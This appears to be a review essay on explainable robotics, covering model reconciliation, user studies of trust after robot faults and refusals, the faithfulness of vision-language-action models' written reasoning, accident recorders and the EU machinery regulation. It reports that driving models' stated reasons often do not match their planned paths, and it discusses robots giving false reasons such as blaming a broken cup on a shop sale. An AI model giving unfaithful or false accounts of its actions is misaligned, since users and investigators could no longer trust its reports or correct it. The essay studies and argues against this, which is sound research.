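The announcement "I am going to the pantry" doesn't change any number in the table. The owner would still have chosen the refrigerator, and now she knows that the robot is doing something else. Sakai and Nagai also distinguish the explanation $\epsilon$ from the plan $\pi^R$ in their notation. The announcement is still useful to anyone in the hall who needs to get out of the way.

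However, the owner may work out the reason herself. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, note that someone who watches a robot drive through a corridor marked as blocked on her map can conclude that the rubble has gone. The owner can draw a similar conclusion from the announcement that the robot is going to the pantry, but only if she trusts it to plan well. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the cold drinks have run out, and expects the robot to go to the pantry 90 per cent of the time if they have. If it goes there by mistake only 5 per cent of the time when there are still cold drinks, the announcement raises her estimate from 10 to 67 per cent. If it makes that mistake 30 per cent of the time, her estimate rises only to 25 per cent. She has most reason to want an explanation when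 the robot is unreliable, and an announcement is then a poor substitute.

The same sentence can be an announcement in one conversation and an explanation in another, depending on what the listener finds puzzling. Harding and colleagues point out that "I took a walk in the park" normally just describes what the speaker did, but it can explain why her shoes are muddy. Similarly, "I am going to the pantry" would explain the robot's left turn in the hall to someone who wondered about it.

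Harding and colleagues argue that an explanation has to convey something the event depended on, usually a cause. The missing can meets this condition, because the robot would have gone to the refrigerator if the can had been there. Making an action less surprising is not enough to explain it. If the robot told its owner that it goes to the pantry every Tuesday, she might stop being surprised without learning what the trip is for.

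### Weak points of the definition

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as a change to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model. This is stricter than everyday use, since an owner who thought the garage would be ten seconds quicker might still find the pantry a sensible choice. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also questions whether explanations need optimal plans. It deals with systems that combine separate choices with continuous quantities, such as a robot whose battery drains as it drives. No algorithm can always find the best plan for these systems. Requiring only that the plan make sense to the user seems closer to what people want, but it is harder to put into software.

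*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) starts from the user's question instead of a model of her beliefs. If she asks "Why not the garage?", the software adds the garage to the problem as a requirement, plans again and compares the results. It could then answer that the garage would have taken 150 seconds instead of 80. The robot doesn't have to guess what she believes, which is a considerable advantage with a stranger. But the comparison only addresses the alternative she asks about, so if she asks about the garage when her mistake concerns the ice, it may not reveal the mistake.

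Sakai and Nagai's formula doesn't require the explanation to be true. "The refrigerator is broken", together with the fact about the ice, would also make the pantry the best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues rule out untrue explanations by allowing only changes that agree with the robot's own model. Sakai and Nagai leave the ethics of untrue explanations to later research.

### Four requirements

According to Sakai and Nagai, a robot that explains itself needs a model that people can interpret, an estimate of the user's model, a way to select the information that matters, and a way to present it. In 2021 they found that research on all four was incomplete. Language models have since improved presentation more than the other three.

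A robot can mention the ice only if its software represents ice explicitly, rather than just as a pattern of numbers in a neural network. Sakai and Nagai hoped that robots would learn interpretable models by themselves, but they found no method that could do this in any environment without human help. Engineers still do much of this work. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm on a wheelchair that can answer questions such as "Why can you not grasp the apple?" A language model compares the question with the robot's list of known objects, its record of what is in the room, and the conditions for each action. The language model can misread obscure labels. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took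 for an Ikea bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of such labels, the system's accuracy in explaining unmet conditions rose from 79 to 92 per cent. A language model can evidently translate a robot's model into everyday words once somebody has built that model with usable labels.

The user's model is harder to obtain. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already had it, and in 2021 Sakai and Nagai found no method that estimated it well. Besch and colleagues infer only the part they need from the user's question. Someone who asks why the robot can't pick up the purple mug presumably believes that the robot has detected one. The software checks, in order, whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether it can already do what the user wants, whether it has detected such an object in the room, and whether an unmet condition is blocking the action. It then gives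 the first mismatch it finds as the explanation. In a simulation based on 13 situations with a missing object, each run three times, it explained the problem correctly every time. The method needs a question, so it can't detect that a silent visitor is puzzled. The researchers also haven't tested whether users find it helpful.

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes software that estimates a user's knowledge from what the robot has told her before. The software calculates the probability that she still remembers a fact after time $t$ as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ sets how fast she forgets. If the probability is 90 per cent after a week, it is about 64 per cent after 30 days. In tests with simulated users, the best version shortened an explanation by 39 per cent for someone who had heard about the topic a week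 earlier, and by only 3 per cent for someone who had not. But it retrieved only about half of the relevant facts from its memory. It also has no record of what people learned elsewhere, so a nurse whose colleague told her about the robot's habits would still get the long explanation.

Selecting the facts soon takes a lot of computation. Four differing facts give 16 combinations to check, and ten give 1,024. On block-stacking problems, the search by Chakraborti and colleagues took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differing facts, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. Computers are faster now, but each additional fact still doubles the number of combinations.

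The methods that Sakai and Nagai reviewed mostly selected moments when the choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward, so they can miss an essential step where the difference is small. Newer research focuses on what will surprise the user. The robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) explains an action only if the user wouldn't expect it to follow the previous one, then records the pair of actions so that it doesn't repeat the explanation. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) puts the parts of a plan in the order that tells the user most. The shortest explanation may not be the best one. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), there can be several equally short explanations, and users value them differently.

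Presentation includes choosing words that suit the listener. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han and Norton, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose arm can't get to an object. An expert operator would hear "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found", and a bystander would hear "I could not reach the object." Language models are good at this kind of rewording. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) derives the content by formal reasoning and uses a language model to make it clearer and shorter.

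Explanations are still slow. The system by Gebellí and colleagues took 3.9 seconds on average to produce one, and the full versions averaged 509 characters, or about 85 words, which take more than half a minute to say aloud. A nurse passing a robot at a doorway would be gone before the explanation began. In one of the system's two test cases, however, a hospital patrol robot sends alerts to the staff's phones, where a nurse can read the explanation when she has time.

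To answer questions about the past, a robot must also have kept the right records, a practical requirement that isn't among the four. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) points out that a robot that changes its plan midway may be asked "Why did you do this instead of that?" and then has to go back over the plan to answer. Han and Norton mention a robot that typically produces 0.1 gigabytes of data a minute, or 144 gigabytes in a day of continuous use, so its engineers have to decide in advance what to keep.

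### Explanations for engineers, and plans that need none

Much research on explainable AI concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Sakai and Nagai describe one that diagnoses influenza and shows that joint pain contributed to the result. If it showed that a scraped knee had contributed, a patient would find the explanation absurd, but an engineer would learn that the program had a fault. The engineer needs to know what the output depended on, whether or not it sounds reasonable, while the robot's owner needs to know how the trip to the pantry will get her a cold drink.

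In practice, the two kinds of explanation can overlap. Suppose the robot's camera missed a cold can behind the milk. "There are no cold drinks left" agrees with the robot's model but is false, and the real cause of the trip is a classifier error. "I did not see any cold drinks" would be more accurate and would give the owner a reason to look behind the milk.

A robot can also avoid the question by choosing a plan that people expect. It could open the refrigerator first, so the owner can see there are no fizzy drinks, and then go to the pantry. This might add half a minute. In the mock search-and-rescue maps of the 2018 study, the robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to justify them. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact, and plans that matched people's expectations had a cost of 16. Sakai and Nagai think that a robot at home will usually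 have time to explain, but that a rescue team may not, in which case its robot would have to choose between an inefficient plan and one that puzzles people.

### Does explanation come first?

Sakai and Nagai argue that explanation is urgent because coexistence depends on communication. But even if it does, robots might be able to meet that need with announcements.

The best argument for starting with explanation is that a reason stays useful for longer than an announcement, which covers only the robot's current action. An owner who learns that there is ice in the pantry freezer can anticipate the robot's next trip there. On a ward, a nurse who knows that the robot avoids wet floors can predict its detours whenever someone mops.

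A reason also gives people something to correct. If the robot only announces that it is going to the pantry, the owner may never find out that it overlooked the can behind the milk. Besch and colleagues build on this by letting the user object to an explanation. If the robot reports that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes its model. The reconciliation then runs in the opposite direction, from the person to the robot. For the operator of a heavy machine, finding such errors early could matter more than understanding any particular action.

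Explanation could arguably also improve every other message. To explain itself, a robot needs to estimate what people expect, and the same estimate would help it decide when to make an announcement. But a robot can use a turn signal or stop well clear of a door without that estimate, so people can benefit from both long before anyone solves the harder problem of estimating what people expect.

The case against begins with Sakai and Nagai's own account, in which the other two questions start from "what". Under their definition, a robot also needs to give an explanation only when the user expects a different plan. A passer-by doesn't know the robot's task, so she often has no plan in mind for it, and a reason would take up the second or two she has to react.

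Kumar (2021), in *Understandable Robots*, describes a broader model by Hellström and Bensch, in which a robot communicates to reduce the difference between its state of mind and what a person believes about it. In the example, a robot stopping for an obstacle flashes a red light at a bystander who expects it to keep moving. The light corrects her belief about what the robot will do. She won't learn the reason unless she knows that red stands for an obstacle, but she can walk on safely without it. The model supports communication in general, and an announcement often satisfies it.

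Passers-by sometimes need a reason. A robot that asks someone to give up her turn may be more likely to succeed if it says "emergency medicine" than "please let me pass". If it has stopped because of a spill, "wet floor" explains the delay and protects her. Both reasons are only two words long, and a designer can write them in advance without estimating what the passer-by believes.

Bystanders need reliable announcements first, so showing that a robot must communicate with them does not show that it must explain itself. The case for explanations is much stronger for people who live or work with a robot for months, because they have expectations that the robot can violate and time to ask about them.

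## When explanations help and when they mislead

People who live or work with a robot have more use for explanations of its actions than passers-by do, but they don't want every action explained. Some explanations improve people's understanding of the robot, while others only make them feel that they understand it.

### When people want a reason

Messages between human teammates offer one clue about when explanations help. In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action*, Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2024) had groups of two to four people search a simulated site for dangerous objects and carry them to a collection area within 20 minutes. Their sensors were sometimes wrong about which objects were dangerous, and many objects were too heavy for one person, so they had to coordinate by text chat. Four researchers labelled 1,000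 of the 2,607 messages.

Roig Vilamala and colleagues conclude that most explanation-related messages sought clarification of decisions or actions. But their category is broad and mainly contains reports and announcements, such as sensor readings, which participants could send with one button, and messages about what somebody was doing, such as "I'll explore in the next room". The researchers also had a label for messages that asked for or gave a reason, but no message received that label from at least three of the four researchers.

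The participants may have had little need to ask "why", because they shared a task and could work out each other's reasons from the sensor readings. They might have asked more often if a robot had been on the team. Teams that sent more messages collected fewer objects, but a larger share of those objects was dangerous. The second finding rests on a correlation of 0.30 across only 20 sessions, which could easily be chance.

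People are more likely to want an explanation when a robot's behaviour surprises them. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, 33 people read about a kitchen robot that did something odd, such as opening the dishwasher before it had collected any cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that they wanted an explanation by 3.3. If the statistical model used the raw scores from 1 to 5, about 42 per cent of people who were not surprised at all would want an explanation, compared with 89 per cent of those in the middle of the scale. The exact figures are uncertain because the 120 answers came from only 33 people.

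The same people rated the usefulness of different explanations from 1 to 5. They gave 4.4 to explanations that named the circumstance behind the action, for example that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding something. Explanations that only restated the action scored 1.5, and those that gave the overall goal scored 1.6. The low score for goals seems to conflict with Gyevnar and colleagues' finding that people prefer explanations that give a purpose, but the person in the dishwasher scenario had set the task and already knew its goal.

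Robots can also give reasons when they refuse a request. *Let Me Explain Why I didn't Take the Action You Wanted!* (Akalin and Riveiro, 2025) compared different modalities for giving them. *Mining multi-modal communication patterns in interaction with explainable and non-explainable robots* (Bensch and Eriksson, 2023) shows that leaving out the reason can cause problems. Twenty people told a humanoid robot, Pepper, how to move pieces in a board game. The players had to discover that some pieces could not move and some squares were out of reach. One version of the robot gave reasons, such as "I cannot reach Cell 3". The other mostly did nothing, or sometimes just said "no".

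Sessions lasted 9.7 minutes on average with the explaining robot and 11.6 minutes with the silent one. Ten people gave the explaining robot 119 instructions, or about 12 each, while nine people gave the silent robot 176, or nearly 20 each. Some of the extra instructions may have been repeats, because the silent robot also failed to respond when the researcher controlling it had not heard the player. A clear "no" every time, even without an explanation, might have saved some of that effort.

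### Before, during or after the action

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) classifies explanations by whether they come before, during or after the event they explain. Earlier explanations seem to work better for faults. LeMasurier, Crandall and Yanco (2024) compared a robot that explained a failure afterwards with one that tracked the assumptions its task depended on and explained the problem as soon as one proved false. People rated the earlier explanations higher on trust, clarity and timeliness. Early explanations would also have a practical benefit on a ward. If a robot reports before leaving the pharmacy that the lift is out of order, somebody else can carry the medicines.

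In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi had 85 people judge scenes of a robot folding and moving clothes. Short, real-time explanations of ordinary actions scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations when the robot changed its plan.

People also need time to use an explanation. In the *Timing Matters* game, players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on one, longer than the nurse has at the doorway. Players reported moderate mental demand and time pressure. Those who found the game more demanding also tended to report more effort and frustration, but this does not show that the timing of the explanations caused the strain.

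A robot can't always wait for people to ask for an explanation. People who have lost track of what it is doing may only smile or look at it, according to *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, 2023). Bielefeld University's *Robot Nao as an attentive explainer* (2025) describes software that uses such reactions, including eye movements, to decide whether and when the robot should explain. The university reports that people made fewer errors with these adaptive explanations.

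### What explanations change

In *Explain yourself!* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), two simulated robots played a competitive board game, and one explained its moves while the other only announced them. People found the explaining robot more lively and human-like, but they did not rate it as more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. These ratings don't measure whether people could predict the robot's next move.

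Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* that people who read their software's explanations of simulated agents' behaviour predicted the agents' future actions more accurately. Measured accuracy is stronger evidence than self-reported confidence, which studies often use instead. *CoRI* (2025), for example, had 16 people rate how confident they felt about predicting a robot's next action. Such ratings can mislead, since viewers of a silent robot in the video experiment by Cohen and colleagues were fairly confident but usually wrong.

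In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied trust after a robot makes a fault. They had 54 people assemble puzzles with a robot programmed to fail by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or moving on with an empty gripper. Afterwards the robot either ignored the fault, said that "something might have gone wrong", or explained what had happened and apologised. People rated its intelligence and trustworthiness higher when it acknowledged the fault, whether or not it named the cause.

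An admission without a reason may therefore provide much of the benefit. The experiment also can't show how much the explanations themselves helped, because the robot that explained a misplaced or dropped piece then corrected its mistake, while the robot that only admitted a problem left the person to correct it. Promises are riskier than admissions or explanations. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure.

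A refusal can damage trust even when the robot is working properly. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help. Half the players read "I'm busy", and the other half read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. The robot came back 30 seconds later in both cases.

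| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. The effect looks smaller on a longer questionnaire, where trust fell between the start and end of the session by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 points with it. Two drops of such similar size are weak evidence that the explanation made a difference, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant.

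The kind of failure also matters. Kox (2025) found that explaining an error repaired every aspect of trust, whereas explaining a deliberate choice repaired only trust in the partner's ability, not in its benevolence or integrity. In the firefighting game, however, ratings of the robot's integrity rose after it explained its choice, perhaps because it was rescuing someone, a reason most players would accept. Explaining might help less for a delivery robot that refused to wait because it was behind schedule.

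Sometimes a robot can regain trust without explaining anything. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then chose whether to bet on its next attempt or on a coin toss, with $2 at stake. When the robot succeeded after a failure, they relied on it as much as if it had never failed. Trying again works well for a dropped block, but it can't undo a mistake such as delivering medicine to the wrong patient.

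### Calibrated trust and measured safety

Higher trust is an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a robot as much as its reliability warrants, so they accept its correct statements and check or reject its incorrect ones.

Suppose a robot reports 100 times that its drawer contains the medicine a nurse ordered, and 80 of the reports are correct. Without an explanation, nurses accept 70 of the correct reports and 10 of the wrong ones. When the robot adds that the pharmacy scanned the package, they accept 78 of the correct reports and 18 of the wrong ones. A questionnaire would show that the explanation had raised trust, but the nurses still judge 80 reports correctly, and they accept eight more wrong medicines.

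Most evidence that explanations can mislead people comes from software that gives advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which explanations supporting an AI system's answer led people to rely on it too much. People tended to believe long, plausible text without checking whether it was accurate or logical. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes similar findings, but also a series of five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand. People in those studies also engaged with explanations more often when a correct decision paid more.

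Whether an explanation helps or misleads seems to depend on how much effort it takes to check. If a robot tells a nurse that the pharmacy scanned a package, she can't easily verify it. If the robot instead lights up the label, she can compare the name on it with her order in a second, which helps her catch a mistake.

There still seems to be no decisive experiment showing that people follow a robot's wrong advice more often when the robot gives a reason. Two studies come close. In one of them, *Let people fail!* (2024), people learned a task with advice from an agent that explained its suggestions. For some, the agent was the humanoid robot iCub. People often dropped their own ideas to follow the agent's suggestions, and later did no better in an assessment than people who had taught themselves. The agents were experts, however, so the only harm was that people learned little from the advice.

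*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested a home-care robot that contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to believe the robot, and most often assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This overtrust occurred whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency, so more information from the robot neither caused nor corrected it.

Trust can also recover after a false explanation. In the puzzle experiment, the robot blamed "some technical issues" for freezing, although the researchers had programmed it to freeze. In the firefighting game, the players could not see the person the robot was rescuing, so an invented rescue would presumably have restored their trust just as well.

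Few studies of explanation measure safety outcomes such as injuries, near misses or the distance between robots and people. The safety ratings in the board-game experiment concern simulated robots, the fires in the refusal experiment were on a screen, and Tabatabaei and colleagues chose faults that could not hurt anyone. Researchers could at least measure distance. *Visual Proactivity* (2026), a study of robots that signal their intent, recorded the positions of the robot and the participant throughout 12 walks per person.

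Near misses are harder to study because they are rare. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 ends in a near miss and explanations would halve that number. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 encounters with explanations and as many without. That is too many for any laboratory to arrange, but a fleet that has made more than a million hospital deliveries could provide them.

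### The stated reason and the actual one

An explanation can be clear, well timed and convincing without being correct. A faithful explanation gives the reasons that produced the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from usefulness. A robot's software may choose better actions when it writes out its reasoning, even if the text does not reflect how it chose them.

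In the SayCan system, which Hunt and colleagues describe, a language model suggests suitable actions and the system then selects from a list of actions the robot has learned to perform. Such a robot might fetch a sponge instead of a mop because it has not learned to lift the mop. If the language model has no access to that part of the decision, it may wrongly attribute the choice to the size of the spill.

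Other systems add a separate explainer that only observes the robot. Zhang, Guo and colleagues train a decision tree to imitate an agent, then give a language model the branch of the tree that leads to the agent's action. In their simulated rescue, the same step could belong to a strategy of exploring rooms first or of clearing rubble first. For agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 ambiguous cases when given the branch, but in none when given only a record of the agent's past situations and actions. A person reading its explanations could easily have missed these failures, since the laypeople in the study struggled to spot invented facts. Even the better explanations describe how the tree selects actions, which may differ from how the agent does.

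A third design seems to avoid the problem because the robot's own software writes the reason before it acts. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, can generate a text $z$ from an observation $o$ and then an action $a$:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\;\pi(z \mid o)$$

The explanation can mislead because, in the first factor on the right, the action depends directly on the observation as well as on the text. The model can therefore compute a movement from the camera images without using the text. Suppose a delivery robot generates "slowing down for the wet floor" when its camera shows both a puddle and a nurse. It may have slowed because of the nurse instead. If so, it would drive through the next puddle at full speed, when the explanation would lead people to expect it to slow down.

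Training does little to prevent this. Developers usually train such models first on recorded movements with written reasons attached, then reward them for better movements. The second stage improves the text only if better text happens to lead to better movements. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 outputs from a driving model before and after this stage. The model's planned paths had often improved even where its reasoning had not.

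They then measured how well words and movements matched in about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The models described the scene, gave a reason, named a manoeuvre and planned a path. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each part fitted the others. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check.

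| Check | Trained only on examples | Then rewarded for accurate paths | Also rewarded for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the scene | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| The reason fits the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| The named manoeuvre fits the reason | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| The path fits the named manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| The path fits the reason | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
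| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The manoeuvre the models named nearly always followed from the reason they gave, so the explanation would sound sensible to a passenger. But even in the most consistent model, the planned path did not fit the reason in 29 per cent of scenes. Rewarding consistency made the paths about 4 per cent less accurate than rewarding accuracy alone.

The match between text and path was much worse for rare hazards. The researchers edited fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The best model's text and path both responded properly, and for the same reason, in 7.6 per cent of cases, or about five scenes. The other three models did so in 4.5 or 4.6 per cent, or about three scenes. All the scores are low, and the differences are too small for the ranking to mean much. In one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned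 to speed up. The best model's path responded to the hazard in about 21 scenes and its text in only 12, so in at least nine scenes its explanation left out the hazard its path responded to. The test is a poor guide to how often this happens on the road, because no model had trained on edited images and none was driving a real car.

A robot arm's written reasoning can also have little effect on how the arm moves. *Fast ECoT* (2025) interrupted a model's reasoning after each step and made it choose a movement at once. If the later steps matter, this movement should differ from the one the model chooses after finishing its reasoning. But even with no reasoning at all, the model chose much the same movement. The researchers suspect this is because the model began as one that had learned to act without writing anything. *Do What You Say* (2025) looks for mismatches while the robot is running by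 checking whether an action would have the outcome that the written plan describes.

Such checks can expose an unfaithful explanation but can't prove that one is faithful. A model could give consistent reasons every time and still compute its movements in some other way. Intervening is a stronger test. If an engineer changes "keep to this lane" to "turn right" in the generated text, the planned path should turn right, and if she edits the obstacle out of the image, the robot should stop avoiding it.

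### The broken cup

A robot may also give a false reason when its software has the true one available. Sakai and Nagai describe a robot that breaks a cup and gives a false reason for buying a new one. If it tells its owner that the shop had a sale, for example, the purchase makes sense to her, so the explanation satisfies their formula even though it is untrue.

The first argument for allowing such explanations is that every explanation leaves something out. A complete account of why the cup fell might include the gripper's force readings and thousands of numbers from a neural network, which would be true but useless to the owner. People also tell each other small untruths to spare feelings, and the owner may prefer not to hear about a cup her late mother gave her. Papagni (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, proposes that explanations should rest above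 all on plausibility, which the robot and the user establish together in context. If nobody can extract the exact cause from a neural network, a plausible account may be the best a robot can offer.

The case against lying is that the owner needs the truth to decide what to do next. If she knew that the robot drops cups, she could keep it away from the good china or have its gripper repaired. The story about the sale leaves her trusting it with the china. If she finds the pieces in the bin, she also has reason to doubt its other messages, including those about safety. The robot could be kind without lying by reporting that a cup broke and saying which one only if she asks.

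Companies may have commercial reasons to prefer false explanations. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, found that people trusted a robot less, and accepted its offer less often, when its reason was implausible. The reason, which involved eating cookies with friends, was acceptable when a human gave it. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot repaired trust best by attributing a navigation failure to external causes. A company that tuned its robots' explanations to maximise trust might therefore produce robots that blame external causes for their own errors.

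An explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. If a robot drops a cup and justifies buying a new one by saying "The old cup is broken," the owner may assume that the cat broke it. A better test is whether the missing information would change what the listener does. The robot can leave out the force readings as a simplification, because they would not affect any decision the owner has to make. But omitting that it dropped the cup is deception if the designers meant her not to find out, since it keeps her from protecting the rest of her crockery. By the same standard, a hospital robot may withhold a patient's name when it explains a detour, but it should not falsely claim that the floor is wet.

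### After an accident

After a robot hurts someone, the people nearby need to know whether it will move again, how to keep it still and whom to call. An investigator needs to find out what caused the injury and whether it could happen again. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of robot failures in emergency-room tasks, similarly distinguishes faults in the system from failures as the user experiences them. Mark Chaney could describe how the West Hollywood collision looked from his scooter, but neither his account nor Serve Robotics' identifies the step at which the software went wrong.

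In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleague Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorders in aircraft. It would continuously log the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. Many cars already have a simpler event recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. For a robot that predicts what people will do, speed and braking would leave out most of the decision. An investigator of the West Hollywood collision would want several kinds of record:

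| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Camera and scanner data | Whether the sensors had a clear view of the scooter |
| Detected objects and predicted paths | Which side the software expected Chaney to pass on |
| Planned path and motor commands | Whether the robot swerved to make room, and whether it reversed |
| Lights, sounds and speech | What he could have known about its plans |
| Messages to and from the remote supervisor | Whether a person was steering |
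| Software version and settings | Whether the rest of the fleet would do the same |

All of these need a common clock, because a half-second mismatch could make the robot appear to have braked before the scooter turned when it actually braked after, or the reverse. Storage is manageable if the recorder keeps only the most recent data and saves it after an impact. At the 0.1 gigabytes a minute that Han and Norton mention, half an hour takes up 3 gigabytes. On a ward, the recordings would show patients, so the hospital would have to limit who can view the recordings and how long it keeps them.

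If a language model controls the robot, the recorder should also store any reasoning the model wrote before the robot moved. An investigator should treat this text only as a clue, because it often doesn't match the movement, and should give even less weight to an explanation the model writes after the accident. The recorded images are more useful because they let her run the same software again with the scooter edited out or the written reason changed. If the robot still swerves in both tests, neither the scooter nor the written reason was the cause. To repeat the original decision exactly, she needs the same version of the model and any random numbers it used. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical for training, but an investigator has only one accident to explain and can spend weeks on it.

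A recorder does not help the injured person if only the company can read it. The company may be at fault, and it can choose which parts of the log to quote. Winfield's comparison with aviation therefore implies a need for independent investigators as well as a recorder, since investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer read the flight recorder after a crash.

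## What law and standards require robots to communicate

European law will soon require some robots to record their safety decisions, though no law yet gives robots a full counterpart to the flight recorder. This duty is in Annex III of the European Union's machinery regulation, along with another on communicating what a robot is going to do and why. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, explains that the regulation applies directly in every member state and leaves most technical details to European standards. The regulation covers machines that are new to the European market, so manufacturers do not have to add messages to robots they have already sold there.

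### What and why, for operators

Section 1.1.6 of the annex lists ergonomic principles. Point (g), which the old directive lacked, is the closest European law comes to what Sakai and Nagai want. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movement, and to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do" (an announcement) "and why" (an explanation).

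The duty is weaker than it looks, because the sentence introducing the list only requires manufacturers to minimise the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, taking the listed principles into account. A manufacturer could argue that its operators are no more stressed when its robot never announces its plans.

The clause also leaves out bystanders. The regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. A nurse who sends a robot on an errand is an operator, but a visitor is not. The regulation calls a visitor in the robot's way an "exposed person" and uses that term in other clauses, so the drafters could have included it here. The part about responding appropriately refers to "people", which might cover a visitor who raises a hand to stop the robot, but the introductory sentence ties that part to the operator's stress.

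It is also unclear which robots the clause covers, because the European Union regulation does not define "self-evolving". The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous, and mention risks from an intended evolution of a machine's behaviour during its life. On that reading, the clause covers a robot that keeps learning at work. It may not cover one whose neural network the manufacturer trained in advance and then froze, even though a nurse would find that robot no easier to predict.

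The word "comprehensible" matters too, because a reason can be comprehensible but false. The driving models tested by Foutter and colleagues, for example, gave sensible reasons that often did not match their planned paths. The law demands more accuracy in the information sent to the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine than in the reasons a robot gives the nurse beside it. Under Section 3.2.4, the supervisor's information must give a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations.

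Finally, the clause sets no test. A European standard could supply one, but EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the regulation yet. Writing the test will be difficult because results depend heavily on the setting. People understood the signals designed by Schreiter and colleagues far better online than in a museum, so the same signals could pass a test online and fail it in the museum. A useful standard would have to specify the noise, the viewing distance and what else the participants are doing.

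Section 1.7.1.1 forbids giving operators so much control information that it overloads them, so manufacturers can't simply add messages until every operator understands. The annex also allows for technical limits: if current technology can't meet an objective, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. This allowance may matter most for explaining why a robot moves, since nobody can yet reliably extract the real reason for a movement from a large neural network.

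### Warnings for anyone nearby

The clauses about danger do more to protect bystanders. Section 1.3.7 requires manufacturers to adapt the prevention of dangerous contact and psychological stress to "coexistence in a shared space without direct collaboration", and it does not limit this protection to operators. A robot that always halts just short of a patient's bed might meet the requirement on contact but fail the one on stress. But the clause does not specify how to prevent stress, so the manufacturer could have the robot slow down earlier and keep further away instead of signalling.

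Section 1.2.2 requires a warning before a machine starts if nobody can check the danger zone and the controls cannot prevent a start. For mobile machines, section 3.3.1 limits this warning to reversing, so it is of little use in a corridor. A delivery robot that has been waiting at a ward door may set off forwards without one. The robot must not start unexpectedly, but the regulation does not specify a signal to tell people that it is about to move.

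Even for reversing, the regulation does not specify how long the warning must last. It requires only that exposed persons have time to leave or to prevent the start. Suppose the danger zone extends 1 metre behind the robot and a person takes 1 second to react. Someone who walks at 1.1 m/s needs a warning of about 1.9 seconds, while a patient with a walking frame who moves at 0.5 m/s needs 3 seconds. A patient who cannot hear the warning needs the robot to detect him.

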